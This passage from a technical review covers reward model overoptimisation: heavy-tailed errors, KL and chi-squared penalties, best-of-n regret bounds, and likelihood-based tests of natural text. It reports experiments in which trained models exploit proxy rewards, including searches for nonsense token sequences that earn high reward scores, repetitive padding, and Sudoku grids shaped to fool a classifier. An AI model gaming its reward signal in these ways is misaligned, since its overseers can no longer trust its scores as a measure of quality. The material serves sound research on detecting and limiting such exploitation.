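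Selection by a score cut-off, which is what a quantiliser does, also fails when errors have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues consider the case where error and true value are independent and the error's tail is heavy, regular and sufficiently heavier than that of the true value. As the cut-off rises, the average true value of the replies above it approaches the overall average, because a very high score is most likely to come from an ordinary reply with an extreme error. The ratio bound still holds, but it loosens as q falls.

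### What the tails of real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues checked whether existing reward models produce heavy-tailed scores. They tested an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B, and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, each 1,024 tokens long, and 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat.

The small model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts both looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Llama texts matter more for the theorem, because a chat model is a more realistic reference model than a random token generator.

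Sampling reveals little about very rare texts, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences with high Starling scores, using a method developed for attacking language models. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with a base score of 0.33, and its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. A model that wrote this sequence 1% of the time would raise its average score by about 0.02 and have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, the same as keeping the best of 1.7 million drafts. Under a KL penalty, this particular exploit therefore gains very little score for the divergence it requires.

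These results are evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in the two models, but they don't rule it out. They are based on measurements of the score U, not the error X. A light-tailed score usually means a light-tailed error, although two heavy tails could in principle cancel. A sample of 16,000 texts is too small to reveal what happens at frequencies of one in a billion, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences. A finite set of texts can't strictly have a heavy tail, so the practical question is whether the scores look heavy-tailed up to values large enough to distort training.

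More recent attacks have found more extreme scores. Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model to exploit Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, by feeding it token numbers directly. The attack can produce nonsense that gets very high scores. With a KL penalty, the scores during training developed a much heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. These scores came from a model that had already learned to attack, so they don't show how rare such scores are under a reference model, only that a normal-looking sample is weak evidence about what a search for high scores will find.

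### Why light tails are not enough

If error and true value are independent and both have light tails, optimisation works well. Kwa and colleagues prove that, when true value has no upper limit, its average under the ideal KL-penalised model grows without limit as β goes to zero. The formula for that model reweights each reply by e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V, so true value rises exactly as it would with a perfect proxy. This result requires tails somewhat lighter than exponential, because with an exponential tail the constant Z becomes infinite once β is small enough, and the formula no longer defines a model.

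The argument depends heavily on independence, an assumption that is hard to weaken. It isn't enough for the proxy to be unbiased, with an average error of zero at every level of true value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true value is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For mediocre replies, with a true value between −1 and 1, the proxy adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. For all other replies it is exactly right.

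The highest scores in this example go to lucky mediocre replies. About one reply in a billion has a true value of 6 or more, but noise lifts the scores of roughly 1.3 in every thousand to that level. The average true value of the replies scoring above 6 is about 0.4. As the cut-off rises, this average goes to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because among the noisy replies the better ones need slightly less luck to reach a given score. The correction doesn't change their conclusion, since true value would rise without limit if the same sort of noise were independent of quality.

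Kwa and colleagues also suggest that true value fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues because the reward models' errors depended on quality. For instance, the features that raise a score may also make a reply worse. Kwa and colleagues consider this the likely explanation if reward models are light-tailed, but they allow that better searches might find heavy tails, or that the reward models in the earlier experiments had them.

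Limiting KL divergence from the reference model cannot prevent the harm that arises when the measure's error depends on true value. In the flattery example, errors never exceed 3, so their distribution has no heavy tail, but true value still falls to zero within 4.6 nats of the reference model.

### Penalties that charge more for large ratios

KL fails under heavy tails because it charges only for the logarithm of the probability ratio. A text that becomes a billion times as common adds about 21 nats, multiplied by how often the system writes it. A stricter measure would charge for the ratio itself. The average of π(y)/ρ(y) over the texts the new model writes is its coverage coefficient, which equals 1 when nothing has changed. The chi-squared divergence is this coefficient minus 1, or half of that in some papers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

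average |X| under π ≤ √(coverage coefficient × average X² under ρ)

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) builds its analysis on this inequality, which needs no assumption about tails beyond a finite average squared error. In the heavy-tailed example above, the model that writes a one-in-a-trillion reply once in a thousand replies has a KL divergence of 0.02 nats but a coverage coefficient of about a million. Limiting the coefficient to 10 would keep the average error to at most 5.5.

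The bounds can be compared on the flattery example and on a proxy made of pure normal noise.

| | Flattery, best of 10 | Flattery, best of 100 | Pure noise, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual average error | 0.29 | 1.90 | 2.51σ |
| Bound from ratio cap | 0.30 | 3.00 | 80σ |
| Bound from coverage | 0.64 | 1.94 | 7.1σ |
| Bound from KL | 1.34 | 2.49 | 2.69σ |

The KL bounds for flattery use the smallest σ that fits its errors, about 0.98, and allow for tied scores. No bound is best in every column. The ratio cap uses only the average size of the error, so it works when a few replies contain all the error but is useless when every reply is slightly wrong. The KL bound does well on noise because σ contains much more information about the tail than the average does.

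A chi-squared penalty also leads to a different optimised model. Instead of weighting each reply by e^(U/β), it gives a weight that rises in a straight line with the score:

π(y) = ρ(y) × max(0, (U(y) − λ)/β)

Here λ is a cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the flattery example, the chi-squared version reaches an average true value of 1.64 at its best setting (β = 0.11), whereas the KL-penalised formula never gets above 1.14. But with a much smaller β, the chi-squared version also produces only flattery.

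Zhang and colleagues generalise the idea with Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order α. As α approaches 1 it becomes KL. At α = 2 it is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient, and as α goes to infinity it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio. They consider scores whose chance of exceeding t falls roughly like e^(−t^θ), where a θ below 1 means a heavy tail. For any α above 1, they prove that a limit on Rényi divergence limits the rise in the average score:

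rise in score ≤ K × (2^(1/θ) × [divergence + constant]^(1/θ) + 2)

K is the scale of the scores, and the constant depends on α and θ. The theorem limits the proxy reward, not the loss of true value. The same proof would limit the overestimate if it were applied to the error instead of the score. The theorem guarantees a finite limit where KL gives none, but the limit is loose. Even for a model that hasn't changed, the formula allows the proxy reward to rise by more than 2K.

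Zhang and colleagues also show that the average score under best-of-n grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ), and conclude that best-of-n avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart. This is right for the size of the score. With θ = ½, going from 100 drafts to 10,000 multiplies the growth term by about four, a large but finite increase. But under the heavy-tailed conditions of Kwa and colleagues, the average true value still returns to the level of an unselected reply as n grows, because best-of-n is a mixture of selections above different cut-offs.

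To test the penalties, Zhang and colleagues made a reward heavy-tailed by raising its absolute value to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on it and judged the results with a stronger reward model. The stronger model's score rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but mostly rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. However, all the penalties had the same coefficient, and Rényi divergence increases with its order, so the higher orders also penalised any given change more heavily. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of the penalty's shape from that of its strength.

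### Small average error, large regret

The bounds so far limit how much a score overstates quality. A user may care more about regret, which is how far the system's true value falls below that of the best policy it could reasonably have followed. A reward model with a small average error can still lead to large regret.

Huang and colleagues prove this for any method that works from a proxy and a reference model. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the proxy on the reference model's replies to one prompt. Let C* be a limit on the coverage coefficient of the policy we want to match. For any method, there are cases in which its regret is at least

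¼ × √C* × ε

For instance, suppose true value runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, which seems small. If the good policy has a coverage coefficient of 400, the regret can still be 0.5. This can happen if the good policy produces only replies that make up one in 400 of the reference model's output. The proxy could be wrong by a full point on all of them and add just 0.0025 to the average squared error, which may be as high as 0.01. Nobody could tell from such a proxy whether these replies are excellent or worthless, and more computation wouldn't help because the proxy doesn't contain that information.

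The reference model has to write good replies often enough for someone to check them, a requirement known in the theory as "coverage". A constraint that keeps a system close to ordinary text also keeps it away from excellent text that is rare. A looser constraint allows better replies but also more error.

Best-of-n has to make this trade with a single number. Leaving out constants, Huang and colleagues show that its regret is at most

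R × C* × log(R/ε)/n + √n × ε

where R is the top of the reward scale. The first part shrinks as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good reply. The second part grows, because a larger batch is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one. It comes from the coverage inequality, since best-of-n has a coverage coefficient of at most n. They also construct cases where the regret really does grow like √n × ε, up to logarithmic factors.

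Even with the best choice of n, the worst-case regret of best-of-n shrinks only like ε^(2/3), while the theoretical optimum shrinks like ε. At ε = 0.01, these are about 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constant factors. Best-of-n does match the optimal rate, however, if the ratio of the good policy's probability to the reference model's is again capped at a fixed value for every reply.

Huang and colleagues designed a method that reaches the optimum by sampling from the chi-squared formula above. It draws a batch of replies to estimate the cut-off λ, then randomly accepts or rejects further replies, with a probability that depends on how far each score lies above λ. Drawing more replies can't push the true value of the method's output below a guaranteed floor, because β controls how cautious the method is and n controls only the amount of computation. But the ideal β depends on ε and C*, which are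 unknown in practice, so Huang and colleagues tuned β.

They compared it with best-of-8,192 on school maths problems, using replies from the small model Phi-3-Mini. Their method's caution mattered most when the proxy was poor. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n was 5.6% less accurate than an unselected reply, while their method was about as accurate as one (0.9% better, within the margin of error). With the largest reward model, best-of-n improved accuracy by 13.1% and their method by 12.4%. Many of their other comparisons showed no significant difference either. They suggest that right-or-wrong tasks suit best-of-n because the ideal policy for such tasks picks evenly among the correct answers and satisfies the ratio cap.

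### What has to be known before a bound means anything

The two language models' probabilities are enough to estimate how far the system has moved, but estimating the error requires judgements of true value.

The size of the error is the easiest part to estimate, but best-of-n selection requires a large sample. If people check m replies from the reference model and find no serious errors, they can be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below about 3/m. Best-of-n can multiply that rate by n. After 1,000 clean checks, they can therefore be confident only that fewer than 30% of best-of-100 replies are seriously wrong. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 30,000 clean checks. These figures assume that the checked prompts resemble the ones users will send, and in the theory of Huang and colleagues, ε is measured separately for every prompt.

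No sample of practical size can show that the error has a light tail, but limiting the scale of the scores guarantees it. If true value and proxy both run from 0 to 1, the error lies between −1 and 1, and σ can't exceed 1. If we know only this and that the average error is zero, the KL bound is tighter than the limit of 1 set by the scale only when KL is below half a nat. For best-of-n without ties, this means at most three drafts.

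Rescaling the proxy can also change the bounds without changing the system. If we raise every score to the eighth power and keep its sign, best-of-n selects the same replies, but the tail of the error becomes far heavier.

The ratio, coverage and KL bounds hold no matter how error and quality are related, provided their conditions are met. They can't show whether true value will keep rising. Checking a sample of the selected replies is a better way to find out, because it measures their average true value directly.

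## Measurements of naturalness: whether a language model's probabilities can define ordinary text

Keeping a search within ordinary text requires a way to tell which texts are ordinary. The usual test is the probability that a language model assigns to the text. Gibberish mostly gets very low probabilities, so a minimum probability excludes most of it. But people also hardly ever write the texts with the highest probabilities, and those all meet the minimum.

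### The likeliest sequence almost never comes up

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone flips it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads. Its surprise, the negative logarithm of its probability, is 100 × −ln 0.6 ≈ 51 nats. A sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has a surprise of about 67 nats, so 100 heads is about 11 million times as probable as any one such sequence. But about 1.4 × 10^28 sequences have exactly 60 heads, so that total comes up 8% of the time, while 100 heads comes up about once in 10^22 attempts.

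A likelihood threshold sets a maximum surprise. If we set it at 71.5 nats, it admits every sequence with at least 50 heads, including the one with 100. A two-sided test also sets a minimum. A band from 63 to 71.5 nats admits sequences with 50 to 70 heads, which come up 97% of the time, and rejects 100 heads by a wide margin. Information theorists call the sequences in such a band the typical set. For a text y of N tokens, the condition is

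|−log p(y)/N − h| ≤ ε

where h is the expected surprise per token and ε is half the width of the band.

The two-sided test still uses only one number. Sixty heads followed by forty tails passes because its surprise is exactly the expected amount, though anyone who saw the sequence would suspect the coin.

### Blank translations and endless loops

The first clear measurements for text came from machine translation. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) searched for a model's most probable translation of each sentence, which ordinary search methods usually miss. Each extra word can only lower a translation's probability, so their program could drop any partial translation once it was less probable than the best complete one found so far. This made an exact search feasible for all 2,169 sentences in a standard English-to-German test.

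For 51.8% of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was blank. An exact search for the most probable translation scored 2.1 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation, while a rough search that kept only ten candidates at a time scored 30.3. The rough search scored higher because it failed to find the blank translations. With a stronger model, a blank was still the most probable translation for 25.8% of sentences.

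A blank translation can be more probable than a good one because a translation's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a good 30-token translation has an 80% chance at every token, its total probability is 0.12%. If the model gives a 0.2% chance to stopping immediately, the blank is more probable. Dividing the log probability by length removes this advantage. Stahlberg and Byrne could run exact search with this correction only on shorter sentences, where it restored normal lengths and scored 36.4 BLEU, close to the rough search's 37.0.

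A better model might not fix the problem that Stahlberg and Byrne blamed on the model. Yoshida and Goyal (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that a little noise in the training data is enough to cause it. Suppose one training translation in 10,000 is blank by mistake, and a long sentence has so many good translations that each has a probability below one in 10,000. Even a perfect model of that data would rate the blank highest. Their exact searches still found degenerate outputs to be the most probable in LLaMA-7B, a much larger model. When they fixed the output length in advance, the most probable outputs became more fluent and relevant.

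Longer texts fail in another way. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages, generating 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each of several methods. They compared perplexity, which is e raised to the average surprise per token. A perplexity of 12 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

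| Method | Perplexity | Texts ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human writing | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Always taking the likeliest token | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, keeping 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Sampling from the top 95% of probability | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Beam search looks for a highly probable text by extending several candidates at once. At these rates, a 200-token passage from beam search is about 10^184 times as probable as a human one of the same length. Much of that probability comes from repetition, because the model gives a phrase a higher probability each time it recurs. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people write less predictably because they avoid stating the obvious. If they are right, even a more accurate model would give human writing a lower probability than text that states the obvious.

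In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained an image model on photographs of animals and vehicles. It needed 3.464 bits per dimension to encode new photographs of the same kind but only 2.389 for photographs of house numbers, which means it gave the unfamiliar images a far higher likelihood. Two other kinds of model gave the same result, but a model trained on house numbers did not give photographs of animals and vehicles a higher likelihood. Image likelihoods are densities over continuous values, so the comparison with text is only an analogy, but the result shows that a model can give high likelihood to a whole class of data it has never seen.

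### Testing for the right amount of surprise

The house numbers had too high a probability to be typical of the image model, which never produced anything like them when it generated images. In a follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) therefore tested for typicality instead. They estimated the expected surprise from the training data, then drew many batches from held-out data of the same kind to see how far a batch's average surprise strays from that value by chance. A new batch fails the test if its average strays further, in either direction, than those of nearly all the held-out batches.

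The test detected several of the cases that likelihood had missed. It can't detect data whose typical surprise falls within the model's own range, and its results for the same pair of image sets varied greatly between models.

Theory and data both support the idea for text. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) prove that as a model generates a longer text, the text's average surprise converges to the average entropy of the model's token predictions, where entropy is the expected surprise of the next token. Their proof doesn't assume that the text's statistical properties stay constant. The average surprise of human writing also seems to stabilise with length. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) measures the surprise of 925 stories posted on Reddit and finds that the longer stories cluster more tightly around a common rate.

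Short replies are harder to test. Five flips of the coin come up all heads 8% of the time, so a reasonable test has to accept that result. Similarly, a band wide enough to accept ordinary one-line answers will also accept many odd ones.

Even a long passage can have the same average surprise as human text without being natural. A loop like those from beam search has a surprise of about 0.4 nats per token, and human text about 2.5. Tokens picked at random from GPT-2's vocabulary average at least 10.8. A passage that is four-fifths loop and one-fifth random tokens would average about 2.5, if the random tokens didn't disturb the loop. In a milder case, Holtzman and colleagues could adjust several sampling methods until the perplexity matched that of human text, but some of the resulting text was still incoherent.

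### What has changed with newer models

A language model's probabilities partly reflect how familiar a text is. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) finds that a statement's perplexity under OLMo, a model whose training text is public, correlates strongly with how often the statement's phrases occur in that text. But perplexity is an uneven detector of unfamiliar writing. *AP-OOD* (2026) tests a small model (160 million parameters) on five kinds of writing that count as foreign to its training data. Detectors are scored by the chance that a foreign text looks more suspicious than a familiar one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Perplexity reaches 99% on tweets but only 48% on a set of reports, and averages 78%. A new detector, which pools information from a text's tokens with learned weights, averages 87%.

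That improvement may not help someone who needs a strict filter much. At a setting that classifies 95% of one kind of text correctly, perplexity misclassifies 59% of the other kind on average, and the new detector misclassifies 56%.

Another improvement is to compare how surprising a text is to the model with how surprising the model expected it to be in that context. Informal human writing has an unusual level of surprise for reasons unrelated to its naturalness, and detectors of AI-written text that use raw perplexity wrongly flag it. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) measures this bias on a scale where 0.5 means none. Adjusting for expected surprise lowers the bias from 0.78 to 0.51, but the adjusted score is worse at recognising text from a variety of generators.

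The adjustment also makes the test worse at catching loops. Once a phrase has repeated several times, the model may give each repeated token a 99% chance. A run of 200 such tokens then has a 13% chance, so the loop is not unusual under the model's probabilities. A fixed band around the human average would reject it.

A definition based on average surprise must also specify whose average to use, because human text and model text have different ones. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared the two in four model families with up to 72 billion parameters. Over the course of a passage, human text stayed about as surprising to the models or became slightly less so. The models' own text started near the same level but became steadily more surprising, as small mistakes fed into later predictions. For encyclopedia articles and stories, this mismatch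 was hardly smaller in larger models, and Cao and colleagues estimate that cutting it to a tenth could take 10^10 times as much data. The mismatch shrank faster with model size for computer code.

Training a model to follow instructions makes its text less surprising, and Cao and colleagues found that text from some of the largest models was less surprising than human text. These models are older than the current leading ones, but rewriting by newer models also makes text less surprising. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three recent models rewrote personal narratives, and the results were scored with GPT-2. The average perplexity of the originals was 22.8, compared with 17.7 after rewriting by GPT-5.4, 20.7 by Claude Sonnet and 21.8 by Gemini 3.1 Pro. A filter with a perplexity limit of 20 would pass the average GPT-5.4 rewrite and reject the average human original. *Human Texts Are Outliers*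 (2025) builds a detector on this difference, treating machine text as the compact normal class and human text as the varied exceptions.

Favouring model-like text may not be a fault, because reward models often learn from comparisons of model outputs and their scores may be most accurate on such text. But designers have to decide whether "natural" means what people write or what the reference model writes, and if they use a probability threshold, they are choosing what the reference model writes.

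### Rewarding naturalness creates another score to exploit

A designer might want the search to prefer natural text instead of only filtering out the rest. The obvious way is to add the log probability to the score, with some weight w:

U(y) + w log ρ(y)

The search now has a new proxy, whose error is X + w log ρ(y). If w is small, the search can still exploit the reward model's errors. If w is large, it looks for the most probable text, which may be empty or repeat the same phrase. An intermediate w may work, but someone has to find it by checking the outputs' true value.

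*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports one such attempt, in which a model answered requests with constraints that a program could check. Each answer that satisfied the checker earned a bonus for its average token probability under the reference model. The average log probability rose from −1.50 to −0.68 per token, equivalent to raising each token's probability from 22% to 51%. Response quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91 as the model learned to write long, repetitive answers with little content. The average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the share of distinct two-token sequences dropped from 0.713 to 0.177.

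How a score handles length affects how the optimised text goes wrong. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), models trained to maximise the total probability of their answers wrote answers that were too short, while models rewarded for low average uncertainty per token padded and repeated themselves. The model being trained also supplied the probabilities in these experiments, so the scorer changed along with the text. Using a fixed reference model would prevent that change.

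A related reward, self-certainty, measures how far the model's predictions are from treating all tokens as equally likely. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) reports that self-certainty improved accuracy without the collapse that rewarding low entropy caused, but *Two is better than one* (2026) finds that when it is the only reward, the model ends up writing templates of about 100 tokens. These results may be compatible, because *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* found that self-certainty was among the slowest of its rewards to degrade, but that all of them eventually failed.

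### Why a KL penalty resists collapse

A KL penalty also uses the reference model's probabilities, but it has an extra term. Written out in full, the penalised objective is

average U − β KL = average U + β × (average log ρ) + β × (entropy of π)

The first two terms are the objective from the previous section with w = β. The entropy of π is the average surprise of the new model's outputs under its own probabilities. It is zero if the model always writes the same thing.

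In the coin example, suppose every sequence has the same proxy score. A model rewarded for log probability alone would produce 100 heads every time, which raises the average log probability from −67 to −51 nats. With the entropy term, the 67-nat loss of entropy outweighs this 16-nat gain, and the objective falls by 51 nats. The best policy is therefore to leave the coin's probabilities unchanged.

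Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that without the KL penalty, the optimal model produces only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. This collapse is therefore a separate problem from proxy error. They interpret the ideal KL-penalised model as the result of applying Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and e^(U/β) as the evidence.

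This handles the problem of the single likely string well, at least for long texts. Always writing the same 200-token loop, at the surprise measured for beam search, would give a divergence of about 78 nats from the reference model. The divergence is smaller for short texts. If the reference model leaves a reply blank once in 500 times, always leaving it blank gives a divergence of 6.2 nats, only slightly more than keeping the best of 1,000 drafts. A proxy that overrates blank replies could easily reward them enough to outweigh that divergence.

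In the Bayesian reading, a reward model that overrates flattery provides wrong evidence, and a sensible prior only slows the move towards the wrong conclusion. The penalty also preserves the reference model's own faults, including the drift that Cao and colleagues measured in long passages.

### Ordinary text that the reward model has hardly seen

Even a perfect test of naturalness would measure how familiar text is to the language model, whereas the accuracy of the score depends on the reward model's training data. GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. In the experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, people compared 20,000 short continuations for each style, or about two megabytes of text. Much of the writing that is common on the web is absent from a sample that small.

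The people who make the comparisons also come from a narrow group. Korbak and colleagues note that most such studies up to 2022 recruited workers only from the United States, or only from the United States and Southeast Asia, and that workers can be biased towards particular varieties of language. A language model trained on the web may assign a letter in Nigerian English a probability typical of ordinary text, while the reward model has been trained on few judgements of similar text, or only on judgements from people who took its idioms for mistakes.

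For this purpose, it makes more sense to measure familiarity against the reward model's own training data, as Dai and colleagues did with their rule about supported tokens. But it is hard to tell where a small data set's coverage ends. A strict rule based on two megabytes of text would reject most good writing, and a loose one would require guessing which unseen texts are similar enough for the scores to stay accurate.

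## Experiments that track true quality while the proxy is optimised

Researchers optimise text against a proxy and score the same outputs with a gold reward model, which stands in for true quality. Gold scores often fall even while the text remains readable. It is harder to tell whether the proxy failed because the text was unfamiliar or because the proxy had learned something false from familiar text.

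### One riddle, 30,000 drafts

Gao and colleagues started with GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human-written examples of following instructions. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from an earlier project as the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of the language model's replies, always marking the reply with the higher gold score as better. They then trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. Afterwards they shifted all scores so that the unoptimised model averaged zero.

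One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The 12-million-parameter proxy chose these answers as the number of drafts grew:

| Drafts (n) | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
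| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The answer goes from right to wrong when the number of drafts rises from ten to a hundred. The tornado answer is a readable sentence about swirling air and sharp debris, and the reference model wrote it without any optimisation. Results for a single question are noisy, as the later recovery shows, but the averages over many questions follow a smooth curve.

### The overoptimisation curves

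Gao and colleagues plotted the average gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β ln d)

α controls how fast the gold score rises at first, and β controls how soon the rise slows and reverses. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, for which earlier sections used the same letter.) Each method has its own values of α and β, which also depend on the proxy.

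For best-of-n, the curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, and falls back to zero at 25 nats. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues note that the formula for the reinforcement learning curve probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

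Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts (about 6 nats), and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). Its coefficient β shrank smoothly as the proxies got larger, so larger proxies could withstand more optimisation.

Gao and colleagues report that gold scores rose and then fell, and they describe a peak for the 12-million-parameter proxy with language models of two sizes. But the maximum best-of-n scores they give for different proxies are predictions from the formula, and a predicted peak doesn't prove that the gold score fell in every run. When β is small, the predicted peak can lie far beyond the data. If β in the made-up example were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the peak would move to 25 nats, and reaching it would take about 200 billion drafts.

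### Why the curve bends

Gao and colleagues connect the two terms to Garrabrant's categories. If independent normal noise were the only error, the gold score would stay a fixed share of the proxy score. The gold curve would then be nearly straight, because the proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d. They therefore attribute the difference in slope to regressional error and the bend mainly to extremal error.

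Best-of-n winners are the same kind of reply as those in the proxy's training data, but they can be rare there. The 90,000 comparisons contain 180,000 replies. About 180 of these should be in the top thousandth of possible replies to their own prompts by proxy score, and about three in the top 60,000th. The proxy was therefore trained on only a few replies as extreme as the best of 60,000, and those were replies to other prompts. When the gold score falls under best-of-n, the proxy is failing on the reference model's own samples, in a range of scores that its training data barely covers.

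The experiments that varied the amount of training data fit this account. More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but using 8,000 different ones did. All the comparisons came from the same kind of source, so the extra ones improved the proxy without changing which texts counted as ordinary.

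In an online discussion of the paper, a reader doubted that the two terms separate the kinds of error so neatly. The first author, posting as leogao, replied that noise of a suitable form can be separated cleanly but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry". It is therefore safest to read β as a measure of how sharply the curve bends, whatever the cause.

### The KL penalty and early stopping

Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. The gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with and without a penalty. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, so they compare its effect to early stopping. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which increased the overestimate without improving the output.

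This result is less certain than the curves. It comes from one language model and one proxy, both with 1.2 billion parameters. In the online discussion, leogao said it was sensitive to training settings and that the team had less confidence in it than in their other findings, although they had seen the same behaviour in other environments. The training algorithm also limits how much the model can change at each step, so even the runs without an explicit penalty were somewhat constrained.

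Distance still matters, because stopping early limits KL, and stopping at the peak of true value avoids the later fall. But finding the peak requires measuring true value, and a KL limit found for one method can't be carried over to another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes increase KL without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour substantially.

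*Better Call Reward* (2026), an experiment with a legal reasoning model, may be an example of answers getting worse while still reading naturally. Between steps 15 and 45 of reinforcement learning, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% while the proxy reward rose. The logged KL at step 45 was only about 0.007. If that is an average per token, a 500-token answer would have a divergence of about 3.6 nats, which is small but not negligible. On a larger set of 320 questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong after training, and only four went from wrong to right. The new answers had more citations and legal jargon and were 86 words longer on average. A filter for competent legal prose would probably have passed them.

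### Three sources of undeserved reward

In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) traced wrongly high rewards to three sources: systematic labelling errors, irrelevant features that happen to accompany good text in the training data, and kinds of text missing from the training data. They demonstrated each with Sudoku, because a program can check exactly whether a grid is valid. A small model completed partly filled grids. A classifier trained on labelled grids estimated the probability that each result was valid, and this estimate was the reward for reinforcement learning.

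| Source of error | Classifier accuracy on test data | Average reward in training | Grids actually valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling errors | 99.3% | Above 0.8 | Under 15% |
| Irrelevant feature | 99.9% | 0.96 | 6.6% |
| Missing data | 96.5% | Above 0.8 | Under 10% |

The figures for the irrelevant feature cover the first 1,500 training steps.

To introduce labelling errors, Pang and colleagues labelled 500 invalid grids as valid in a set of a million examples. These were the only grids in the set that ended in 7. The classifier then accepted every one of 1,000 randomly sampled invalid grids ending in 7. During reinforcement learning, the share of the model's grids ending in 7 rose to about 85%, although only 0.1% of the correct solutions ended in 7. A model that simply imitated the examples labelled valid got 74.7% of its grids right.

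A support constraint would not have prevented this, because the training data included grids ending in 7. A tight cap on KL divergence could have limited it. If the model originally ended 0.1% of its grids in 7, raising that share to 85% requires a KL divergence of at least 5.4 nats from the original model. Pang and colleagues did use a KL penalty, but for the Sudoku experiments they generally chose the penalty strength that gave the highest proxy reward.

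The classifier came to rely on an irrelevant feature without any mislabelled training data. In 99.9% of the invalid training grids, the last nine numbers contained a repeat, so the classifier could do almost perfectly by checking for repeats. The model learned to avoid them, but 92.8% of its grids without repeats were still invalid. This failure is hard to distinguish from one caused by missing data, because the classifier's rule failed on a kind of grid that was rare in its training data. Only about 200 of the 200,000 invalid training grids had no repeat, while the model produced over 120,000 such grids in its first 1,500 steps.

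Pang and colleagues found the same kind of error in machine translation from Chinese. Experts who marked mistakes in a set of translations left 98.3% of the ellipses unmarked. A reward model trained on their marks rated ellipses highly, and after reinforcement learning more than three quarters of the translations contained one. Overlap with human translations fell from 23.1 BLEU to at most 21.0, despite a KL penalty. In another run, the translation model put the word "conduct" into sentences where it made no sense. A test of naturalness might catch those sentences but miss the ellipses, because an ellipsis is normal punctuation.

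Confining optimised text to what resembles the training data works best when the measure's errors come from gaps in that data. In this version of the Sudoku experiment, every training grid ended in 1. The classifier wrongly accepted 1 in 1,000 invalid grids with that ending, but 659 in 1,000 with other endings. A rule that admitted only grids ending in 1 would have removed most of the errors. Another classifier, which judged whether summaries were faithful, had no summaries shorter than seven tokens in its training data. When Pang and colleagues trained a summariser on its scores, over 90% of the resulting summaries had at most two tokens. A minimum length taken from the training data would have excluded them.

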